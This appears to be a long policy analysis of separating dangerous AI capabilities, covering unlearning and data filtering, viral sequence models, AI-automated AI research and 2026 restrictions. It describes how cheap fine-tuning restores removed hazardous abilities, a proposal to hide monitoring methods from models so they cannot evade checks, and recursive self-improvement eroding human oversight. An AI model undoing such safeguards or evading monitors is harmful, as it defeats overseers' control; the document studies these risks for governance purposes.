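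Lee and colleagues found direct evidence of this overlap when they mapped a model's internal activity just before it answered each question. The region that contained 90 per cent of the hazardous virology questions also contained 43 per cent of the harmless ones, so a change that affects everything in that region will also affect much of ordinary virology.

To limit collateral loss, Ronchetti records which directions in the network's activity matter for harmless questions and permits changes only in the other directions. One version of his method kept at least 99.6 per cent accuracy on matched harmless questions. But it lowered the score on hazardous cybersecurity questions only from 41.1 to 39.1 per cent in one model and from 38.4 to 31.5 per cent in another.

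Unlearned knowledge tends to come back because much of it remains in the network. O'Brien and colleagues report growing evidence that safeguards added after training fail to remove the structures that hold the knowledge, so a little further training can make them usable again. In Ronchetti's tests, a model that had gone through standard unlearning regained half of the lost ability within 30 steps of fine-tuning. His own versions resisted for the full 100 steps he tried, but O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs for 10,000 steps. Roland and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mostly reversed the unlearning method they compared with GRAM.

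Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should stop trying to erase dangerous knowledge. Their method teaches a model the hazardous answers in a specially marked context and trains it to refuse the same questions everywhere else. The largest Qwen model trained this way got 17.9 per cent of the hazardous questions right and 74.2 per cent of the harmless ones, both better results than RMU's. Versions that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at telling which questions to refuse. The refusals were still far from precise, since the model refused 30 per cent of harmless virology questions when it had to write its own answers.

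Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an ordinary model did. This is compatible with the earlier finding, though the two seem to conflict, because a filtered model can recognise that a question belongs to a subject missing from its training data but can't make fine distinctions within that subject. Rathi and Radford's models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Filtering is better for open-weight models, because Lee and colleagues' method protects a model only if the company keeps its weights secret. If the weights are secret, keeping the knowledge and controlling access to it may disadvantage legitimate users less than filtering does.

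### Leaving out code, or only hacking

The most drastic way to keep a model from hacking would be to train it without any computer code. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared models pretrained with and without code, at sizes from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Adding code improved reasoning about ordinary text by up to 8.2 per cent relative to training on text alone, and made the models about twelve times better at programming. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) found that more code helped with mathematics and tasks that need structured output, but could harm performance on some tests of grammar and factual knowledge.

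These experiments suggest that a model without code could still reason fairly well about everyday subjects. They are less informative about current models, which learn much of their reasoning in later training, often by working on programming problems. Neither experiment measured hacking ability. A model trained without any code would also be almost unable to program.

In autumn 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried to exclude only hacking ability from a very large open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that cyber-related material had got into both its later training text and its reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed the material from both and kept general programming.

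The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the restricted model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the restriction. The restricted model failed about twice as often. It still did better than the company's previous model, so the restriction removed less hacking skill than one generation of progress had added. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

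This comparison is valuable because it involves two versions of one commercial model, which the evidence from released models mostly lacked. Most of the hacking skill remained without the security material, which supports the view that the skill comes largely from general training. However, the test combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so exploitation alone could have fallen further than the combined score did. The comparison also doesn't measure collateral loss, which would require both versions' scores in programming and reasoning.

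Filtering training data has so far worked much better for removing dangerous knowledge of biology than of hacking, probably because a model can still learn how software fails from ordinary programming material.

### What a user can supply afterwards

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Their filtered models did badly on the questions unless they were given the abstracts. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

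The two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance* have drawn different lessons from it. In a University of Oxford announcement, Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", which is a stronger claim than the results support. Kyle O'Brien has become more doubtful. When he wrote the paper in the summer of 2025, he thought a model would add little if an attacker already had the relevant documents, because the attacker could read them. O'Brien (2026) now considers this a mistake. He knows how to program, but agents that run his experiments day and night still help him enormously. By the same reasoning, an attacker with the right documents could benefit greatly from a model that can plan and carry out the work. O'Brien thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and worries that the paper was too optimistic.

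A capable model might also reconstruct what the filter removed. Someone replying to O'Brien pointed out that a model with good general chemistry and physics could derive the principles of a bomb without having read about bombs, and that preventing this would damage its general reasoning. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they note that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses. The existing experiments can't rule this out because the largest models in any of the filtering experiments, those of O'Brien and colleagues, had 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class with about 3 trillion.

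### Knowledge, skill and autonomy

These experiments mostly tested whether a model could answer questions or predict text. Making a weapon also takes practical skill, such as working out why a procedure failed. Removing facts should make that harder, but none of the experiments measured by how much. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects text about a subject, which may not be the text that teaches the ability.

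None of them tried to filter out autonomy either. O'Brien and colleagues suggest why this would probably be difficult. They distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing any particular facts. Filtering out toxic text has had mixed results. Models that saw little of it were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, and were not consistently harder to retrain. Planning and persistence are like these tendencies because models don't learn them from a small set of documents. Novels, business reports and repair manuals all show people pursuing goals, and developers later deliberately train models to complete long tasks.

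Rathi and Radford propose a narrower filter that would remove text about how developers test and monitor AI systems. A model that had never read about these checks might be less able to evade them. The researchers expect their results to extend to this filter, but they have not tested it. A model trained this way could still plan and act on its own.

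## Models trained on biological data

A language model learns biology from text, along with everything else people write about. Some researchers instead train models directly on DNA or protein sequences. These models are the strongest candidate for a branch of AI that could be restricted separately, because they have their own data, developers and uses. Chatbots and coding assistants would work the same without them.

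### How sequence models differ from language models

DNA is a long string of four chemical letters. Some stretches encode proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so biologists write proteins as strings of letters too. A sequence model treats these strings much as a language model treats text. The Arc Institute, a Californian research nonprofit, trained its DNA model Evo 2 to predict the next letter. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares this to how language models predict the next word. Protein models such as Meta's ESM-2 learn to fill in amino acids that the developers have hidden.

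Evolution has removed most sequences that don't work, so a model that can tell likely sequences from unlikely ones has learned something about which of them function, even though its training data doesn't label what each sequence does. Researchers can change one letter of a gene and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two versions. A large drop in probability suggests that the mutation is harmful. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

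Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished the risks of language models from those of models trained on biological data, which he called biological design tools. Language models may make biological weapons accessible to more people by explaining existing knowledge to those with little training and helping them when an experiment fails. Biological design tools may increase the maximum possible harm by helping a skilled group design a pathogen worse than any in nature. Sandbrink described many of these risks as speculative. His distinction resembles the one between OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biology.

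### What Evo 2's developers left out

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. Because they published the weights, they could not use access tiers to keep dangerous abilities from the public, so they excluded some viral genomes from the training data. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi) but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria.

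Evo 2 was poor at predicting the genomes of the excluded viruses. Brixi and colleagues also found no correlation between its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses and laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked. When they tried to make the model produce proteins from human viruses, the output was effectively random.

Evo 2 performed well on other tasks. It was competitive with leading protein models of a similar type on bacterial and human proteins. A classifier built on it could also identify harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Given a random harmful variant and a random harmless one, it would rank the harmful one as more dangerous about 95 per cent of the time. The exclusion did not restrict bacteriophage research, and *From prompts to genomes* reports that genome models have now produced working bacteriophages that differ substantially from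 natural ones.

Brixi and colleagues did not train a second Evo 2 with the viruses included, so their results don't measure how much ability the exclusion removed. Viruses evolve quickly and their sequences vary greatly, so the model might have been fairly poor at them even if it had been trained on them.

### A comparison with and without viruses

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with a different model, ESM-2. The team, which included researchers from AISI and Oxford, trained it at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. One test measured how well each version ranked mutations by their effect, on a scale where 0 means no relation to the laboratory results and 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows how much the score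 rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Gain with viral proteins in training | Gain without them |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

When trained without viral data, the models improved with scale only about a third as much as usual on viral proteins, but almost as much as usual on other proteins. Such a gap indicates a branch that can be restricted separately. The gap also widened as the models grew, as Rathi and Radford found with medical text.

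The filter could also be narrow. Excluding only the proteins of human-infecting viruses removed 0.11 per cent of the database entries. Excluding all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8 per cent, about 42 times as many entries, but the 650-million-parameter model's loss of accuracy on viral sequences was only about 1.6 times as large.

The results are less reassuring for individual virus families. In the largest model, most of the damage to mutation predictions was in retroviruses, and Maiwald and colleagues could not be confident that predictions for other families got worse at all. ESM-2 is also relatively weak on viral proteins to begin with, and the tests measure prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

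The small loss on non-viral proteins is good news for most biologists, but vaccine designers would still lose the ability they need.

### Whether further training restores the ability

Brixi and colleagues warned that training Evo 2 further for a particular task might get around the exclusion. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the team tested this by training the model on human-infecting viruses. Afterwards it was better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody knows what fraction of the missing ability came back.

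Maiwald and colleagues could measure that fraction, and it was close to 100%. Even for their largest model, the computing cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but the study can't show how large they would have to be.

They also estimate that someone with suitable training text could undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had pointed out that such text is expensive to produce, but most of the relevant protein data is already public. If the computing is cheap in both cases, a filter's durability depends mainly on how hard it is to get the data the developer left out.

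### Restricting the data by level of hazard

Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting biological data before it reaches developers, using five Biosecurity Data Levels with stricter controls for more hazardous data.

| Level | Data it would cover | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None required |
| 1 | General sequence and structure data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
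| 2 | Data on traits such as the ability to jump between species, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity and credentials |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the known natural ones, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening before access |

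At the top two levels, scientists would run their programs on the data inside a secure computer system, and staff would check what left it. A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the detailed rules. The rules would apply to both private companies and scientists with government grants. Scientists would get guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal.

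A rule about data has practical advantages over the other ways of restricting these models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, which means too many developers to supervise easily. Limits on computing power would restrict the wrong models. The largest version of Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10^24 operations, by its developers' estimate. That is more than twice the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so the model could be legal only under an exemption. But Maiwald and colleagues' largest models took only about 6 × 10^21, assuming the usual six operations per parameter for each piece of training data, and the treaty would not even require monitoring for a run of that size.

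A complementary approach would control the finished tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 proposal to set access to each tool according to its risk. Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello made the proposal in a report for the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Tiered access would not help with models whose weights are already public, such as Evo 2.

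Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the data proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more cautiously, as support for data controls in general, so it may not extend to the five levels.

### How much data and research the levels would affect

Bloomfield and colleagues expect the "vast majority" of biological data to stay at level 0, but they give no percentage. As a rough guide, viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group covered by level 1, account for between 0.11 and 4.8 per cent of entries in the protein database that Maiwald and colleagues used. The higher levels would cover much less. Because the rules would apply only to newly created data, their immediate effect would be smaller still, and they could not stop anyone from restoring abilities that depend on data already online.

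The share of research affected is harder to estimate, because a fraction of a per cent of all sequences could still be most of what a particular virologist uses. Even level 1 would add paperwork to her routine work. A small laboratory might struggle with the secure systems unless the government paid for them, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend.

The most direct challenge is whether the controls would slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of COVID-19, when scientists around the world needed the virus's sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. This exemption would probably have covered most of the COVID-19 response,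 but not research done before an outbreak, such as work on a vaccine for a virus that has not yet spread among people. Officials would also have to recognise an outbreak quickly.

Virus researchers already say that caution about these models has hindered their work. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* argues that technical and biosafety problems have limited the use of the ESM and Evo models in virology, and presents a model trained for viruses instead. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes virus models trained on data that included human pathogens, and argues that they pose much less risk than Evo because they analyse sequences and do not generate whole new ones. But ESM-2 is also an analytical model, and Maiwald and colleagues still consider such models open to misuse. Neither paper objects to the data levels, but both show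 that virologists want models with the knowledge that Evo 2's developers left out, and will build them if nobody else does.

The levels also rest on an assumption that scientists have only partly tested, which is that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, such as how well they spread, to become good at predicting those traits. Bloomfield and colleagues, who make this assumption, acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can learn to predict the other traits from ordinary sequences, controls on the measurements will achieve less. Some related evidence from Maiwald and colleagues is encouraging. Leaving out one group of viruses mostly harmed performance on that group, so their models were not simply inferring the missing group from the others.

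### General models that operate specialised ones

Sandbrink expected the two kinds of risk to combine once language models could operate design tools for people without the expertise. *ABC-Bench* (2026) notes that general models do well on biological research tasks when they have suitable tools. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a sensitive protein-design project and withheld its details. They divided the project into a planning task and eight practical steps, and gave 15 general models the necessary specialised software.

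Seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused every task. Of the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Cai and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 11 human experts. Claude Sonnet 4 matched their average score at operating a design tool, and both models beat the experts' average at choosing among finished designs. The models also wrote more complete plans, although the experts had only an hour for theirs.

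They were much worse at devising a design strategy. Only Gemini 3 Pro got every practical step fully right at least once in ten attempts. If its success rates on the eight steps are independent, it would complete all of them in a single attempt just under 3 per cent of the time. This rate is low, but both models were well behind the leaders by the time the results appeared in September 2026. The refusals show that companies can withhold this help, at least from users of closed models. The four open-weight models mostly did worse than the best closed ones.

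Models trained on biological data are already less separate from mainstream machine learning in use than in training. A general model can help people use a design tool they couldn't have run on their own, which weakens the protection that the tool's difficulty provided. It can't supply viral data the tool wasn't trained on, but it might help someone with the programming needed to train the tool further. The main obstacle would then be access to the data.

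A developer could also add biological sequences to a general model's training data. Sandbrink thought language models might eventually outperform specialised tools at biological design. Then there would be no separate tool to restrict, but a rule about pathogen data would still apply to the general model's developer. The rule would be much less effective against a government or company that produces its own data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders can't easily judge what a model could learn from datasets they can't inspect.

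### Why the same approach does not carry over to hacking or planning

Evo 2 and ESM-2 use mainstream machine learning methods, so banning an algorithm could not have separated them from the rest of the field. Their developers could separate viral sequences from the rest of the data because databases record which organism each sequence came from. Viral genomes are usually already labeled, whereas Rathi and Radford had to train a classifier to label their medical text.

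The most hazardous biological data is also scarce, because measuring how a mutation changes a virus takes a laboratory, trained staff and money. A government can find the laboratories that do this work. Programming has no similar limit, because a developer who lacks data on hacking can produce it on a computer. Planning has no distinct body of data to restrict.

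## AI that does AI research

AI research has no distinct body of data to restrict either. Much of it is programming, and the rest is mathematics, statistics and judgement about which experiments to run. Yet many people who fear a loss of control worry most about this use of AI, because each model might help to build a more capable one until people can no longer follow the process. To prevent this recursive self-improvement (RSI) without restricting ordinary AI use, governments have to define the boundary between the two.

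### From code completion to a self-built successor

In its most limited role, an AI assistant suggests the rest of a line of code as a programmer types. With a larger role, a model writes a whole program from her description and works out why it crashes. An agent might run an experiment overnight, such as training a small network with 20 different settings, and report which worked best. A system with a still larger role would make decisions that researchers still mostly make themselves, such as which experiments to run and what to put in the next model's training data. A fully autonomous system would plan, train, test and deploy its successor without anyone's help.

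The early steps take the same skills as any other programming. A program that trains a language model reads files, does arithmetic on large tables of numbers and saves the results. A hospital team training a network to read X-rays needs almost the same help from an assistant as a researcher at an AI company does. Making a model bad at AI research would probably make it bad at the hospital's work too.

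To build its successor, an AI system would also need skill at long projects, but customers want that skill in ordinary assistants too. It would also need the company's training programs, a huge number of chips and permission to use them. Ordinary assistants don't have this access, and a company can withhold it even from a model that has every relevant skill. A rule about who or what controls the training of new models therefore looks more practical than a rule about what models are able to do.

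### Code, surveys and work that Claude "leads"

Much of the public evidence about how much AI research is done by AI comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That measures Claude's share of the coding, and research involves a lot besides coding.

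Anthropic had also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026) tried to convert this into *researcher uplift*, the factor by which a researcher's total output increases. One standard economic model treats research as a product of coding and other work. If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, and AI multiplies their code by *c* while their other work stays the same, then

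uplift = c^β

For people who spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. METR found an uplift above 2 with every model it tried. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. AI may write longer programs than a person would, and people may ask for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. If only half of the code counted, the uplift in this example would be 2.

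In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", which by the company's definition still involves human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, though Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. Claude could also lead many routine projects while people made the few decisions that mattered most for the next model, so its share of the work may differ from its share of the progress. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated the company's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. This assumes that the work people still lead will be as easy to hand over as the work already handed over.

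Employees' own estimates are much higher but much less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Experiments still take time to run, for instance.

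People can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a trial that METR ran in spring 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers listed 246 tasks and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the trial still gives good reason to distrust self-reports. When METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR's *Featured Research* warns that this may also be too high.

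### What METR measured inside Anthropic

METR did a more thorough study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and its spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence too, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models "on well-specified tasks" at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

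The index covers well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check, so METR accepts that it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low if automating more of the research speeds it up further. The result also depends on unreleased models. As thezvi points out, one could argue from released models alone that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace.

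METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the old rate of progress is set at 1, the new rate is 1.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and other causes for 0.18. On these figures, Anthropic would have improved at 1.18 times the old rate without AI, and its actual rate was about 1.6 times that.

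The difference between 1.6 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of capability improvements. In an August report, the company said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR later reviewed that report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

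Anthropic's own position was also changing as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A few days before METR published its findings, the company told investors in an amended share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said in a second amendment, on 10 November, that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, but outsiders can't check the company's expectations of future models the way they can check a test score.

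### Redactions and spending on computing power

Outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence either. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This concern is reasonable if acceleration is dangerous, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it access and free use of their models.

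Other critics say that Anthropic is improving faster mainly because it spends more on computing power. METR's finding about training does not fully answer them, because agents that write code, design experiments and produce training data also use computing power, and the leading companies have increased this spending enormously since METR's baseline period. If the critics are right, AI is still speeding up the research, but Anthropic has to keep paying for more agents to sustain the effect. Progress would then slow once spending stopped growing.

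METR looked for limits of this kind in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of a serious one over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, argues that people are using one name for two different things. *Weak recursion* means that a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, or railways carried materials for new track. *Strong recursion* means that a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which, as far as Ball knows, has never happened.

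Ball regards METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion and sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. Anthropic's models may be improving on well-specified tasks, but he suspects that human researchers usually write the specifications, working towards objectives set by human managers. METR's interviews support this view, because Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them.

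He accepts that weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than ever before, and could significantly increase the danger from the best systems. He still opposes banning it. He argues that the abilities that might help someone make a chemical weapon could also lead to new materials, and that when AI finds flaws in software, an enemy may already know about them. AI companies also use AI to monitor their agents, strengthen their security and study how their models work, so a ban would set back safety research as well. He wants the law to prevent AI from developing its successors with little or no practical human oversight. For the largest companies, he also supports outside evaluators, audits and disclosure of serious incidents.

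OpenAI hopes to build an AI researcher by March 2028, so it would lose a great deal from a ban. That is a reason to examine Ball's argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants much tighter limits. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), a statement of 28 September, its policy director, Mark Brakel, urges countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe. He attributes the idea to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, and does not say whether he means strong or weak recursion. On Ball's account strong recursion does not exist yet, so a limit on that alone would have nothing to restrict for now. A limit that also covered weak recursion would apply to most of the programming at any leading AI company.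 Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute condemned Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can build itself. This suggests that the institute objects to at least some of what companies are already doing.

The best reason to act before strong recursion arrives is that a company may reach it gradually. At first a researcher approves every experiment, later just each project, and eventually only the finished model. Each change saves time and looks minor. Gwern argued that the pressure to drop human approval also grows as the AI gets faster. METR has already seen signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role at Anthropic.

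Waiting for full autonomy would also mean ignoring the danger of faster research. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May, one of its criticisms was that the company had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. If a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the time for the next by a third, the following ones take 8 months, then a little over 5, then about 3.5. People could approve every step and still have less and less time to test each model before it helped to build another. But research also tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. If each generation also took one and a half times as much work as the last, development would stay at 12 months.

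Ball's distinction therefore helps identify who is in control but is little help in judging how much time people have to react. He and Brakel both want binding rules on AI companies, but they disagree about whether the speed of AI-assisted research is risky enough to justify giving up its benefits while humans still control it.

### What Amodei asks companies to slow

In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked companies to limit how fast their models improve, whatever the cause, whereas Brakel wants to limit one way of improving them. KSL quotes Amodei as urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

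Under Amodei's proposal, a company could keep using AI for research as long as it held back elsewhere, perhaps by training less often. It could also give its agents more safety work. Under Brakel's proposal, it could keep improving its models as fast as human researchers and additional chips allowed. For customers, Amodei's proposal resembles the training cap in the invented example at the start, because it would delay useful and dangerous abilities together. It does not depend on dangerous AI being a separable branch of machine learning.

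Limiting the pace of AI progress depends on being able to measure it. Even with extraordinary access to one company, METR could conclude only that progress had probably sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. If a regulator ordered Anthropic to return to its earlier rate, it might take many months of scores to find out whether the company had complied.

Anthropic has not promised to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the original share filing as committing the company to host outside evaluators and making the rest of the plan conditional on the whole industry taking part. He also sees "closing the loop" (using AI to build better AI) as the core of Anthropic's business plan, because the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen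 Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. METR was still reporting roughly doubled progress at Anthropic in October.

### Four ways to write a rule

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A legislator could answer with a rule about human approval, developers, computing power or tasks.

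A law could let companies use AI throughout their research but require human approval for certain decisions, such as starting a large training run or giving an agent more computing power. This option is closest to what Ball wants. If the law required approval for every experiment, it would also forbid harmless automation, such as a program that tries out settings for the hospital's X-ray network overnight. If it required approval only for major decisions, ordinary users would hardly notice it, but it would miss nearly all of the acceleration that METR measured, because people were already in charge. Approval could also become a formality. If agents proposed 500 experiments a day, a researcher would need more than eight hours to spend one minute on each.

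Legislators could instead regulate only the few companies with the most capable models. The hospital would be exempt, and inspectors would have few places to visit. But unless the law defined research separately, a limit on using AI within those companies would also affect someone fixing the billing system or looking for security holes. The rule would not cover a smaller company that bought access to a leading model and used its help to build a rival, or the small team that Steven Byrnes imagines discovering a new algorithm. It would not cover foreign developers either, which is one reason Brakel wants technology for verifying how chips are used, to support a future agreement that includes both the US and China.

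**Computing power for experiments.** New training methods often need testing on many chips, so a limit on computing power for experiments could slow research even if AI supplied unlimited ideas. The limit would also apply to experiments that people designed without AI, including safety experiments, and could affect scientists developing large models for weather or proteins. It would not cover improvements found through analysis or very small experiments, and it would become less effective as methods became more efficient. Nor would it cover the computing power that agents use to write code and plan research, unless the law counted that separately. From outside a data centre, an agent working on the next model may look much like one working for a customer. The company's records should show the difference, and Anthropic gave METR data on its agent spending, so an inspector with similar access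 could probably enforce such a limit.

The last option is to list tasks that AI may not do, such as inventing training algorithms or preparing training data. This comes closest to banning RSI, but it would interfere most with ordinary work. A student who asked a chatbot to improve her small network might break the law. So might O'Brien and colleagues or Rathi and Radford, who used language models to help decide what to filter out of their training data. The rule would miss general programming that speeds up AI research indirectly, for example by making experiments start sooner. Companies could also describe a forbidden task as something else, as they could record training in attacks as training in debugging.

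Combining the rules would avoid some of these mistakes. A law could apply only to developers with very large amounts of computing power, require a named person to approve each major training run, and limit how much computing power their agents may spend on improving models. It could set a separate, more generous limit for safety research. But Ball notes that studying how models work can also make them more capable, so companies would have a reason to classify as much work as possible as safety research. Hospitals, students and most software companies could go on using AI as they do now, though they would get better models more slowly if the limit on agents were strict enough to reverse much of the acceleration that METR found.

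## What stopped and what continued under the restrictions of 2026

During 2026, AI companies and the US government stopped some AI work that they considered dangerous and let other work continue. These episodes are useful evidence about whether dangerous work can be separated from the rest of machine learning. However, nobody knows how fast each company would have moved without the restriction, and most of the accounts come from the companies themselves.

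### Access tiers for hacking skill

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview in April to government and technology partners that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, but ordinary customers had to wait for Mythos's other capabilities because there was no public version yet. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

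Fable 5, which went on general sale on 9 June, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with safety filters added. The filters limited help with hacking and blocked some questions about biological research. More controversially, Anthropic made Fable 5 give worse answers about how to build powerful AI models, so the company was already restricting some AI research tasks for its own customers.

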